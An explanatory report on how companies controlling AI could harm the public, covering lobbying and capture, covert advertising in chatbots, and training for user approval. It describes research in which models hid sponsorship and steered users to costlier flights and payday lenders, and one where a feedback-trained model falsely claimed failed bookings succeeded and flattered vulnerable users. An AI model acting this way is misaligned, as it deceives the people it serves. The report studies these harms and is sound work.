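# Corporate control of powerful AI and the public good: manipulation, lobbying and the crowding out of citizens

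## What is the worry about companies that control powerful AI?

A handful of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They train the models, set the instructions the models follow, and sell access to people who chat with an assistant, firms that build products on the models, and government departments. Critics worry about what happens when a company's interests conflict with the public's. A company could use its systems to get more out of its customers than is good for them. It could also use its money and technology to loosen the laws that govern it, and might eventually have more political influence than voters.

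A compact statement of the worry comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a survey written at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The survey covers malicious use of AI, competitive races to build it, accidents inside the organisations that build it, and systems that escape human control. The passage on corporations belongs to the part on malicious use, next to a longer warning about totalitarian governments. It is four sentences long and makes four claims that one can test separately:

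1. Companies may use powerful AI to manipulate customers into spending more, even where this harms the customers' own wellbeing.
2. Companies work to weaken the laws and policies that restrict them, as they have long done by lobbying.
3. The power that AI confers could give companies unprecedented control over the political system and "entirely drown out the voices of citizens".
4. All this could happen even if the people who make the systems know them to be self-serving or harmful, because they gain by reinforcing their power and lose by sharing it.

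The survey states only the remark about the history of lobbying as fact. It qualifies the other claims with "may" or "could" and cites no source for them. Other parts of the survey offer some argument. Advanced AI needs data centres, computing power and large stores of data, which few organisations have. A section on persuasion explains how AI could tailor messages to individuals, though it focuses more on disinformation than on shopping. A section on corporate competition describes the Ford Pinto, which Ford set out to design and build in only 25 months and sold with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions.

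The survey doesn't explain how a company's ownership of a persuasive system would lead to citizens no longer counting. It gives no argument for the words "unprecedented" and "entirely", and no probability for the outcome. The Center for AI Safety's own shorter web version keeps the manipulation of consumers and the influence on politics, but drops the silenced citizens and the guilty knowledge. These may have been dropped because the Center was retreating from the claims, or just to save space.

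Some of the four claims can also be true while others are false. A company might manipulate shoppers but have no influence over legislators, or lobby very effectively for a product that does people good. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. An experiment in which a chatbot talks volunteers into a worse purchase shows that such manipulation is possible, but showing that a company has done it requires other evidence, such as a court record, a filing or a leaked instruction.

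### What the words mean

In the debate over AI companies, "the public good" means the wellbeing of everyone a company's conduct affects, customers or not, and their ability to take part as citizens in making the rules they live under. Economists use "a public good" differently, for something like street lighting that one person can enjoy without using it up and nobody can stop others from enjoying. A company's profit counts towards the public good, since owners and employees are members of the public too, but the company damages the public good when the harm to others outweighs that gain.

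Persuasion is any attempt to change beliefs or choices, whether honest or manipulative. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons to weigh. Suppose a chatbot tells a runner with a bad knee that a more expensive shoe has more cushioning. If that is true, the chatbot has given a reason the runner can accept or reject. The chatbot is manipulating the runner if it falsely claims that only one pair remains, or if it brings up the shoe just after the runner has admitted to feeling worthless. Some cases fall in between, such as a list of true facts chosen to favour one brand.

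Lobbying is contacting officials directly, usually for pay, to influence laws, rules or their enforcement. A company that hires a former legislative aide to ask committee staff for a longer compliance deadline is lobbying, and the request may be reasonable. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Lobbying can lead to it, but so can a regulator's prospect of a well-paid job in the industry.

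The chemical company DuPont, whose internal documents Shapira and Zingales (2026) analysed in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, is an example of what capture can look like. DuPont helped to shape the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which let chemicals already in use stay in use and relied on manufacturers to report damaging facts about their own products. When such facts did reach the regulator, DuPont could soften enforcement by hiring former regulators, both locally and nationally. Hiring former officials does not prove that an agency has stopped doing its job, but the law served DuPont better than it served the people drinking the company's chemicals.

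Astroturfing is an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. For example, a company might pay a contractor to send officials thousands of letters under the names of people who never wrote them.

Companies can also exert pressure that fits none of these terms. In February 2021 the Australian government proposed a law to make platforms such as Facebook and Google pay for the news they distribute. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the parties reached an agreement (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*).

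### How a firm can do harm without malice

The simplest worry is that a company's transactions will harm people who are not party to them, which economists call a negative externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples from AI. When a company trains a model on data gathered from the web, people who never bought anything from it lose some of their privacy. When a system draws a false conclusion about someone, that person suffers the consequences and may never learn why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the usual inference that companies may invest too little in preventing harms they do not pay for.

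A different problem arises when customers cannot judge quality, as George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of sound cars hold them back and average quality falls. AI products are also hard to judge. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares them with aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. A developer that spends heavily on making its system safe has trouble charging for that safety because it is hard to prove to customers.

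Competition can also discourage caution. Testing takes time and money, so a careful company loses if the first to market wins a lasting lead. Askell and her co-authors, all at OpenAI when they wrote, call this a collective action problem, because every company might prefer a careful industry but none can be careful alone without falling behind. They cite Microsoft's call for regulation of facial recognition, a case where a company that wanted safeguards had reason to want its rivals bound by them too. They acknowledge that being first may bring no advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also say that treating companies as pure profit-seekers is a worst-case assumption, one they don't find plausible because the people who run and staff companies often care what their products do.

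DuPont shows how far profit and welfare can diverge, with figures attached. The company used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. By 1984 its executives knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood, and they had just learned that it was in the drinking water of nearby communities. They could have installed an incinerator to cut the emissions. Shapira and Zingales put the sums as follows, all in 1984 values:

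| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the incinerator to DuPont | $18.8 million |
| Health costs to nearby residents without it | $369 million |
| Fines and settlements DuPont would pay if caught | about $100 million |

For society the choice was easy: spend $18.8 million to avoid $369 million of harm. A company that looks only at its own accounts makes a different comparison. It sets the cost of the incinerator against the penalty multiplied by the probability, *p*, of having to pay it, and it installs the incinerator only if

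*p* × $100 million > $18.8 million,

that is, if it thinks the chance of being caught is above about 19%. Suppose the executives had put it at 10%. The expected penalty is then $10 million, polluting comes out $8.8 million cheaper than abating, and the public is some $350 million worse off.

The penalty looks small because it came so late. The amounts on public record total more than $1.1 billion, but DuPont paid most of that in 2005 and 2017, and a present-value calculation heavily discounts money due decades ahead. The health figure is deliberately low, covering only 70,000 residents and six diseases. However, the comparison assumes that the incinerator would have worked, and nobody knows what chance of exposure the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales infer that it was under 19%, because exposing the company took a string of unlikely events. They also chose DuPont because such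 a respected firm seemed an unlikely offender, so the case shows that a harmful choice can be profitable, but not how often it is.

Nobody at DuPont had to want people to fall ill for the company to cause harm. Critch and Russell (2023) call this "willful indifference" in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies. They classify harms by asking whether an identifiable group is behind the technology, whether that group expected a large effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it intended harm. Willful indifference describes creators who foresaw the harm and did not seek it, but let it happen as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. If they had not foreseen it, the same harm would be classified as "worse than expected".

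The fourth claim of the 2023 passage in effect predicts that some AI companies will be willfully indifferent. Critch and Russell illustrate this with an invented firm, X-corp, which automatically tests variations of its product and keeps whatever attracts more users. The testing comes to favor versions that win users by causing them to make trouble for one another that only X-corp's tools can fix. Some employees complain, and one of them brings in an outside auditor, who cannot make sense of the system and finds no fault. The story raises a difficulty for the fourth claim, because a company running an opaque system can avoid knowing about the harm it causes by never looking very hard. As an invented example, it is not evidence about real companies, for which tobacco and social media are better precedents.

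### The standard reply, and where it fails

The standard reply is that companies cannot get away with this for long. Customers who learn that a product is harmful stop buying it or pay less, rivals offer something better, and victims sue. A company that plans to last twenty years will therefore take the harm into account now. Many experts find this persuasive. Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 survey that asked leading financial economists whether profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities. 47% said no and 30% said yes. Having several checks also helps, since victims can still sue when a regulator has been captured, and a scandal can still break while a lawsuit is in progress.

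Damage to a company's reputation can hurt it. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, by Armour, Mayer and Polo, examines how companies' share prices changed when financial regulators penalised them. According to a summary on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, the fall in share value was on average nine times the penalty. This held only when the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the company, such as buyers of mis-sold financial products, and the announcement had no effect on the share price when the misconduct had hurt outsiders.

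If the pattern among financial firms also holds for AI companies, it divides the four claims by whether the people harmed are customers. Manipulated customers deal with the company, so reputation ought to restrain manipulation if they find out about it. Citizens who lose influence over a law are outsiders, and investors would have little reason to value the company less because of harm to them. Even with customers, the effect depends on the kind of harm. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails to deter harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. A sales tactic that costs each of ten million users a few dollars a year causes highly dispersed harm.

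Competition works when customers can compare products and switch. A company that slants its advice will lose users if they can tell which assistant gives unbiased advice, but if they can't, the more agreeable or more profitable assistant may win. The race to release first also reduces testing.

Liability has the longest list of exceptions. It fails when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, and it weakens when judgment comes decades later. It also fails when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, in which case lawyers call the company judgment-proof. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that market forces back up liability fairly well for accidents involving a company's own products and much less well for harm to outsiders. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for some AI risks and works for a company that underwrites such risks, so he has an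 interest in the remedy, though the diagnosis is a common one in law and economics. Liability has a more basic gap for the political worries, because lobbying is legal and courts do not award damages to citizens whose letters go unread.

All of these checks failed in DuPont's case, largely because the company controlled the information they depended on. Shapira and Zingales count 33 years between the 1984 decision and significant penalties. By the time the news came out, the executives responsible had died, retired or gone unmentioned in the press.

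### What changes when the product is AI

Companies have always advertised, flattered and bargained, but a chatbot can tailor a conversation to each person and do so with millions of people at once. A television advertisement shows everyone the same thing, and a salesman can adapt to only one customer at a time. Each further chatbot message costs almost nothing, so a tactic that would never repay the wages of a human sales force may be worth trying on everybody. People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a shop. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots sold as friends or lovers, and argued that whoever controls such a chatbot could use its users' trust and personal details to persuade them.

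Central control may matter more than any of this. A company that wanted a thousand salespeople to mislead their customers would need them all to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. With a chatbot, a few employees can alter the answers that every user receives by changing its instructions once. Each user sees only their own conversation, so they may not notice a slant that would be obvious across a million of them.

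The same centralisation also makes the company easier to check. An investigator with access to the system can ask it the same question ten thousand times, varying only the information it is given about the person asking, and measure how the answers change, a test that nobody could run on a sales force.

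## Can a chatbot steer what people buy without their noticing?

A company that runs a chatbot can favour a product in several ways, and users can see only some of them. The most open is a labelled advertisement below the answer. The model replies as it would have without the ad, and a separate system chooses which ad to show. Users can see where the answer ends and the ad begins.

Steering is harder to notice in a ranking. If a chatbot lists five laptops, users see the order but not whether the company sorted them by suitability or by payment.

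The company can also put its preference in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. One sentence telling the model to prefer certain airlines may be enough, because the model can choose what to praise, compare and leave out in each conversation. The answers don't have to get noticeably worse. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve ads in their replies lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Promotional text can also reach a model through the external tools it uses, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) looks at ads that arrive in those tools' results. Either way, users may see only the recommendation, not what prompted it.

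### Selling a model's neurons

A company could even leave the instructions alone and change the model's internal workings. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, propose a market for doing this. A language model contains a great many small units, called neurons, each of which takes a numerical value (its activation) as the model processes text. Some neurons push the model towards naming a particular brand. The scheme finds them and rents them out:

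1. The platform gives the model fill-in-the-blank sentences that call for the brand's name and scores each neuron by how much it raises the probability of that name. It then subtracts the neuron's average score for competing brands. A neuron that merely helps the model talk about hotels drops out, and one specific to Hyatt stays.
2. While the model writes an answer, the platform doubles the activations of the *k* highest-scoring neurons and rescales the layer so that its overall size stays the same. Multiplying by 1.5 or less had little effect, and multiplying by 3 often made the model repeat the brand name over and over.
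3. The platform offers each advertiser a menu of values of *k*, each with a price *p*. The advertiser takes the option with the largest *v* × *C*(*k*) − *p*, where *v* is what a click is worth to it and *C*(*k*) is the click rate it can expect with *k* neurons amplified.

In one example, a user who has been watching news of a humanitarian crisis asks where to donate. At a price of zero, the platform amplifies nothing and the answer mentions the Red Cross briefly. For 0.372 (in the simulation's units), the platform amplifies 200 neurons, and the answer gives more detail and a link. For 0.419, it amplifies 700, and the Red Cross appears much earlier. An advertiser would pay the extra 0.047 to go from 200 neurons to 700 if the extra clicks were worth more to it than that.

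Yun and colleagues tested the amplification on 100 pairs of brands in three small open models. Amplifying more neurons generally produced more brand mentions. No human users took part. A language model rated the answers for likely clicks and for quality, and the platform's pricing formula includes a penalty for low quality. Quality here means relevance and coherence, which can be rated by reading one answer at a time. Rating answers this way is unlikely to reveal that another brand would have suited the user better.

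Of all these methods, this one would be the hardest to detect. Users would see a fluent answer, and even a journalist who obtained the system prompt would find no evidence of it there. Yun and colleagues also describe alternative designs, including one in which advertisers bid on successive pieces of the text and another that inserts ads separately from writing the answer. With the second design, the company could at least label the ads.

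### An experiment with book buyers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tests how much the method affects what people choose. It reports two experiments with 2,012 American e-book readers, both preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and picked one to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants.

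One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, made by OpenAI (GPT-5.2), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Pro), DeepSeek (v3.2) and Alibaba (Qwen3 235b). For some, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For others, it was instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. Another group used the same persuasive chatbot but got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted titles. For the last group, the chatbot was instructed to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so.

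| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would give about 20%. Moving from a search page to a chatbot therefore made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap between those two conditions could be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade made the difference with all five models.

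The labels had surprisingly little effect, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. However, Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled condition about three weeks after the unlabelled one, on a separate group, so this comparison is less reliable than those within a single experiment. Readers can skip the labelled parts of a search page, but here the sales talk ran through the whole conversation, including what the chatbot said about the unlabelled books.

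Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, and these people account for most of the low scores. In the plain persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did identified the promoted books correctly about 80% of the time. With concealment, 14.6% reported bias. The figure for the labelled group may be too low, because some participants may not have thought of an openly sponsored book as a sign of bias.

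In the transcripts, the models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and seldom for the rest. They tied the sponsored book to what the reader had said about themselves and wrote on average 67 more words about it. They also attached caveats and warnings to the other books, or described them flatly. The more a model played down the alternatives, the more likely the reader was to choose a sponsored book, and this link was stronger than for any form of praise. This is a correlation, since the models chose their tactics to fit each conversation. But it suggests that people miss the steering because they can discount enthusiasm but have no way to notice the good things a chatbot left out about another book.

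Outright fabrication was rare. Whether the rest of the persuasion counts as manipulation depends on the experimental condition. Telling a reader that a thriller matches her taste is honest persuasion if it is true. Warning her off a rival book because it isn't sponsored is harder to defend, and a chatbot that hides its purpose deceives her about why it praises or criticizes any book.

### A million shoppers

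Suppose a million people shopped as these participants did. With search placement, 224,000 would choose a sponsored book. With a chatbot told to persuade them, 612,000 would, which is 388,000 more. At the catalogue's average price of $7.40, those extra choices would be worth about $2.9 million in sales. A chatbot that also concealed its intent would shift only 183,000 choices, but about 854,000 of the million shoppers would report no bias, so a company worried about complaints might well prefer it.

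These sums are probably too high for a real shop. The participants were choosing a free book, and between 61% and 70% gave it up when offered one dollar instead, so most of them evidently would not have paid $7.40 for it. If the shift applied only to the third or so who kept their book, and the chatbot had steered them as often as the rest, the total would be around 130,000 choices.

The experiment also doesn't show that anyone was worse off. Because sponsorship was random and the chatbot drew its suggestions from the closest matches to each request, a sponsored book was about as likely to suit the reader as the other suggestions. Participants kept their books at similar rates in all five conditions, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the models had produced real conviction. But keeping the book is a coarse test, since it detects a loss only when the book is worth less than a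 dollar to the reader, and participants couldn't compare the book they took with the one they would otherwise have taken.

Some participants minded once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. When everyone could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, or roughly one keeper in seven, but barely changed on the search page. The experiment therefore shows large, mostly unnoticed steering in one short session with low stakes. It doesn't show what would happen with a mortgage, or with an assistant that someone has trusted for a year. Real advertisers would also target the people most likely to want their products, which could make the steering stronger and, in some cases, less harmful.

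### When the sponsored option is worse

To test for harm, researchers need a sponsored product that is a bad deal. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with simulated customers. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant whose owner earns commission from a few airlines, and had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. The system prompt suggested favouring the sponsoring airlines but left the choice to the model.

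Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Rates ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with GPT-5.1 at about half and Gemini 3 Pro at 37%. When a simulated customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

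The models also treated customers differently according to how rich they seemed. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a well-paid job and 49% of the time to poorer ones. To separate the motives, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the airline's commission and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* + *β* × (*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γ* × *r* × *c*ₛ

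Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and non-sponsored flights, *w* is the customer's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. *α* measures the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, *β* the weight it gives to the extra cost relative to the customer's wealth, and *γ* the weight it gives to the company's earnings. A $700 surcharge exceeds the total wealth of a customer with $500 but is only 0.35% of the wealth of a customer with $200,000, so a model with a positive *β* will recommend the sponsored flight to the second customer but not the first.

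Most models fitted that description, and they responded much less consistently to the commission. They seem to have followed the suggestion they were given unless the customer plainly could not afford it, rather than calculating the company's profit. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights costing $198 more to wealthy users than to low-income users who typed the same request. Hiding the users' financial details largely closed the gaps on flights across the models tested.

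Comparing the models to a travel agent on commission is a much weaker defence of what they did in another test. A person in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders where this was necessary for the user's benefit. These lenders make short, very expensive loans to people who struggle to repay them. Nine of the ten models tested recommended them at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can be made to refuse.

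### A prompt that undoes the steering

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the researchers added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1.0%. For the OpenAI models, it fell from 53% to zero.

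Part of this result is built in, because the expensive flight was always the sponsored one and the request was to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without any table worked nearly as well, at 2.4%. A more informative test was to ask the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines, without mentioning price, which brought the rate down to 3.7%. So these models do comply when a customer objects. But the customer has to suspect something first, and most of the book buyers suspected nothing. A shopper looking for a novel also has no single measure, like price, to sort the table by.

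Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. In their version of the payday-loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. They argue that someone in distress can't shop around, so only safety training can help. They may be right, but they did not try their requests on the loan test, so their work doesn't show whether a wary borrower could have avoided the recommendation.

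Their replication also gives reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. Both teams used a language model to classify the replies, and the sponsored rate for the same replies varied from 47% to 71% depending on the classifier. An early version of the replication produced a rate of 4.7% because the classifier repeatedly ran out of space before giving a classification. The finding that many models go along with a sponsor still holds, as does the effect of the customer's request, which barely changed from one classifier to another.

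### Advertising in ChatGPT

The cases described so far were all experiments. The largest real-world case is ChatGPT, where OpenAI says its approach is quite different. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test ads at the bottom of answers for American users on the free plan and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription (Fortune, 2026). The ads started in February.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown fast. *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, which OpenAI published on 31 August 2026, put the company's advertising revenue at an annualised run rate of $1 billion, which is the current pace projected over a full year, not money already earned. The Daily Upside noted that OpenAI had forecast in April that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers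 had used them. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users in August, so the run rate works out at about a dollar per user per year.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's ads are always labelled and separate from its answers, that advertising does not influence those answers, and that advertisers do not see private conversations. But the system does use the conversation to choose the ad. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a dedicated language model that interprets what the user wants across several messages, and an auction that picks the advertiser. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also use the user's wider history with ChatGPT.

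If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT's advertising is much closer to the mild conditions of the book experiment than to the persuasive ones. Putting sponsored books first in a chat hardly changed what people chose, and an ad below a finished answer is easier to skip than the first book in a row. Ads matched to a conversation may well work better than randomly sponsored books, but users can at least see that they are ads.

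OpenAI has a financial incentive to weaken its promise to keep ads separate from answers. Most ad campaigns are now billed by the click or aim at a result such as a purchase, so OpenAI earns more when an answer leaves its reader inclined to buy. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI began showing visual ads while users wait for ChatGPT to finish processing. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (Geo News, 2026) reports that in September it had begun testing agents sponsored by businesses with a few American advertisers. If people end up talking to a seller's agent inside ChatGPT, the promise will cover less of what they read. None of this shows that OpenAI has let advertisers influence its answers.

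Outsiders could test the promise by sending the same shopping questions many times from accounts with and without ads, before and after a company starts a campaign, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends that company's products. They would need to repeat each question because the answers vary. For their audit *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 responses to product questions from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search, and the recommended products often changed when they asked again. They also found that the version of ChatGPT sold to programmers drew on very different websites from the consumer version, so a test has to use the consumer version. The audit did not test whether advertisers affect the recommendations.

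It did find that when ChatGPT recommended products, it stated a personal preference in 79% of its responses, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries. An assistant that tells people what it would buy has more influence over them, which its owner could someday decide to sell.

Other companies have set different limits on advertising. Google said in January that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, but it already ran them in its AI summaries. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that Google uses both the user's query and the text of the generated answer when serving those ads. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise ads on its other apps. The flight tests show how xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude respond to a sponsor's instruction, but not whether either company sells advertising.

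### Who gains when ads pay for the service

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. Ji and colleagues built an economic model that supports this argument, but only within limits. In the model, a single company offers several plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. Better quality costs more to provide, but it also makes the ads more valuable, since a more capable assistant better understands what the user wants. Ads also reduce quality, because they may bias the answers, weaken trust in them, or make people withhold personal details that the assistant needs.

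Consider first a company that can only sell subscriptions. Each customer has a number *θ* between 0 and 1 for how much they value quality. A good cheap plan brings in customers with a low *θ*, but it also tempts those with a high *θ* to switch down from the expensive plan. Allowing for that loss, a customer is worth

*v*(*θ*) = *θ* − (1 − *F*(*θ*))/*f*(*θ*)

to the company for each unit of quality, where *F*(*θ*) is the share of customers at or below *θ* and *f*(*θ*) is how densely customers cluster there. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to 2*θ* − 1, which is negative for the bottom half. The company offers those people nothing useful, although they would have got some value from it.

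Advertising can make these customers profitable to serve if the ads they see earn enough, and some then get a useful assistant for the first time. But people on the middle plans, which carry some ads, get lower quality than they would have under subscriptions alone, because part of any improvement would be wasted on them and the extra advertising income does not make up for it. People on the ad-free plan also lose, because they have less reason to switch down when the middle plans are worse, and the company can charge them more for the same service.

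In this model, advertising funds better service at the bottom of the market but worsens it in the middle. A moderate cap on ads can leave consumers as a whole better off than either a ban or no limit, because it limits the damage while keeping some of the income that funds the cheap plans. Cheaper computing also helps, because the company then provides better answers with fewer ads, though its total advertising income may still rise.

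The model has one company and no rivals, and the size of each effect depends on quantities that nobody has measured. It also assumes that customers can see how much advertising a plan carries and will pay less if the ads make the service worse, which gives the company a reason to limit them. That assumption works for labelled ads below an answer, but it would not work for a chatbot like the one that hid its purpose from the book buyers, because customers who don't notice the steering have no reason to ask for a lower price.

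## Do AI products keep people engaged at the cost of their wellbeing?

In the experiments with sponsored books and flights, someone had to write the instruction to favour a product. But a company can also train a chatbot to be manipulative without intending to. Users' approval is easy to collect, and engagement (measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits) brings in subscription and advertising revenue. A model trained to increase either one may learn to flatter people or make them dependent if that works best.

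### How training for approval can produce manipulation

Developers refine chatbots through reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a thumbs-up counts the same whether the advice was good or the user just enjoyed hearing it.

Suppose that out of every 100 users, 98 approve only of honest advice and two approve only when the chatbot tells them what they want to hear. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that flatters everyone gets two. A model that can recognise those two people and flatter only them gets all 100, so training pushes it toward this. The company would see the change as a two-point rise in average satisfaction.

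Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced this result in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and never told it to manipulate anyone. Other language models played the users. In each round, these simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers trained the model towards the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones.

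In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage them. When its booking tool had failed, a booking assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, a claim users could not check. An advice chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks of risky acts users were considering, and another learned to agree with even the most extreme political opinions.

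The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background details and behaved properly with everyone else. It showed no difference from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (pleasing the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest) and toxic language.

Two attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

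The simulation shows that training for approval can have these effects, but it does not measure how often real people reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues designed some of their simulated users to reward bad advice. The vulnerable users' profiles included hints that they were gullible, although the researchers report that the targeting also appeared without such hints. They tested only fairly small models.

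Later work with real people supports one part of the argument, that many users prefer a sycophantic model. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 participants discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was the one 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave objective advice. A company that let users vote on its next model could therefore get a sycophantic one even if no user had asked for flattery.

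### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their simulation, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. It updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Both are the company's own account, but it admits to a good deal in the longer one.

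OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Changes involving memory and newer data may also have contributed. The company called this an early assessment, and its posts don't give the weights of the different signals.

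Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet its release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

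The update had trained the model to win users' approval. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which only confirmed that users approved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would let volunteers try some updates early and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

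OpenAI corrected this mistake within days, which counts in its favour. But the sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected ChatGPT's general behaviour. If the model had flattered only the few people who rewarded it, as in the simulation, most users would have had no reason to complain.

### What companion apps say to a user who is leaving

Some apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these chatbots say when a user tries to leave. In three sets of real chat records, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and goodbyes were more common in longer conversations. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

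The researchers tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model posing as a user chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers classified the replies.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
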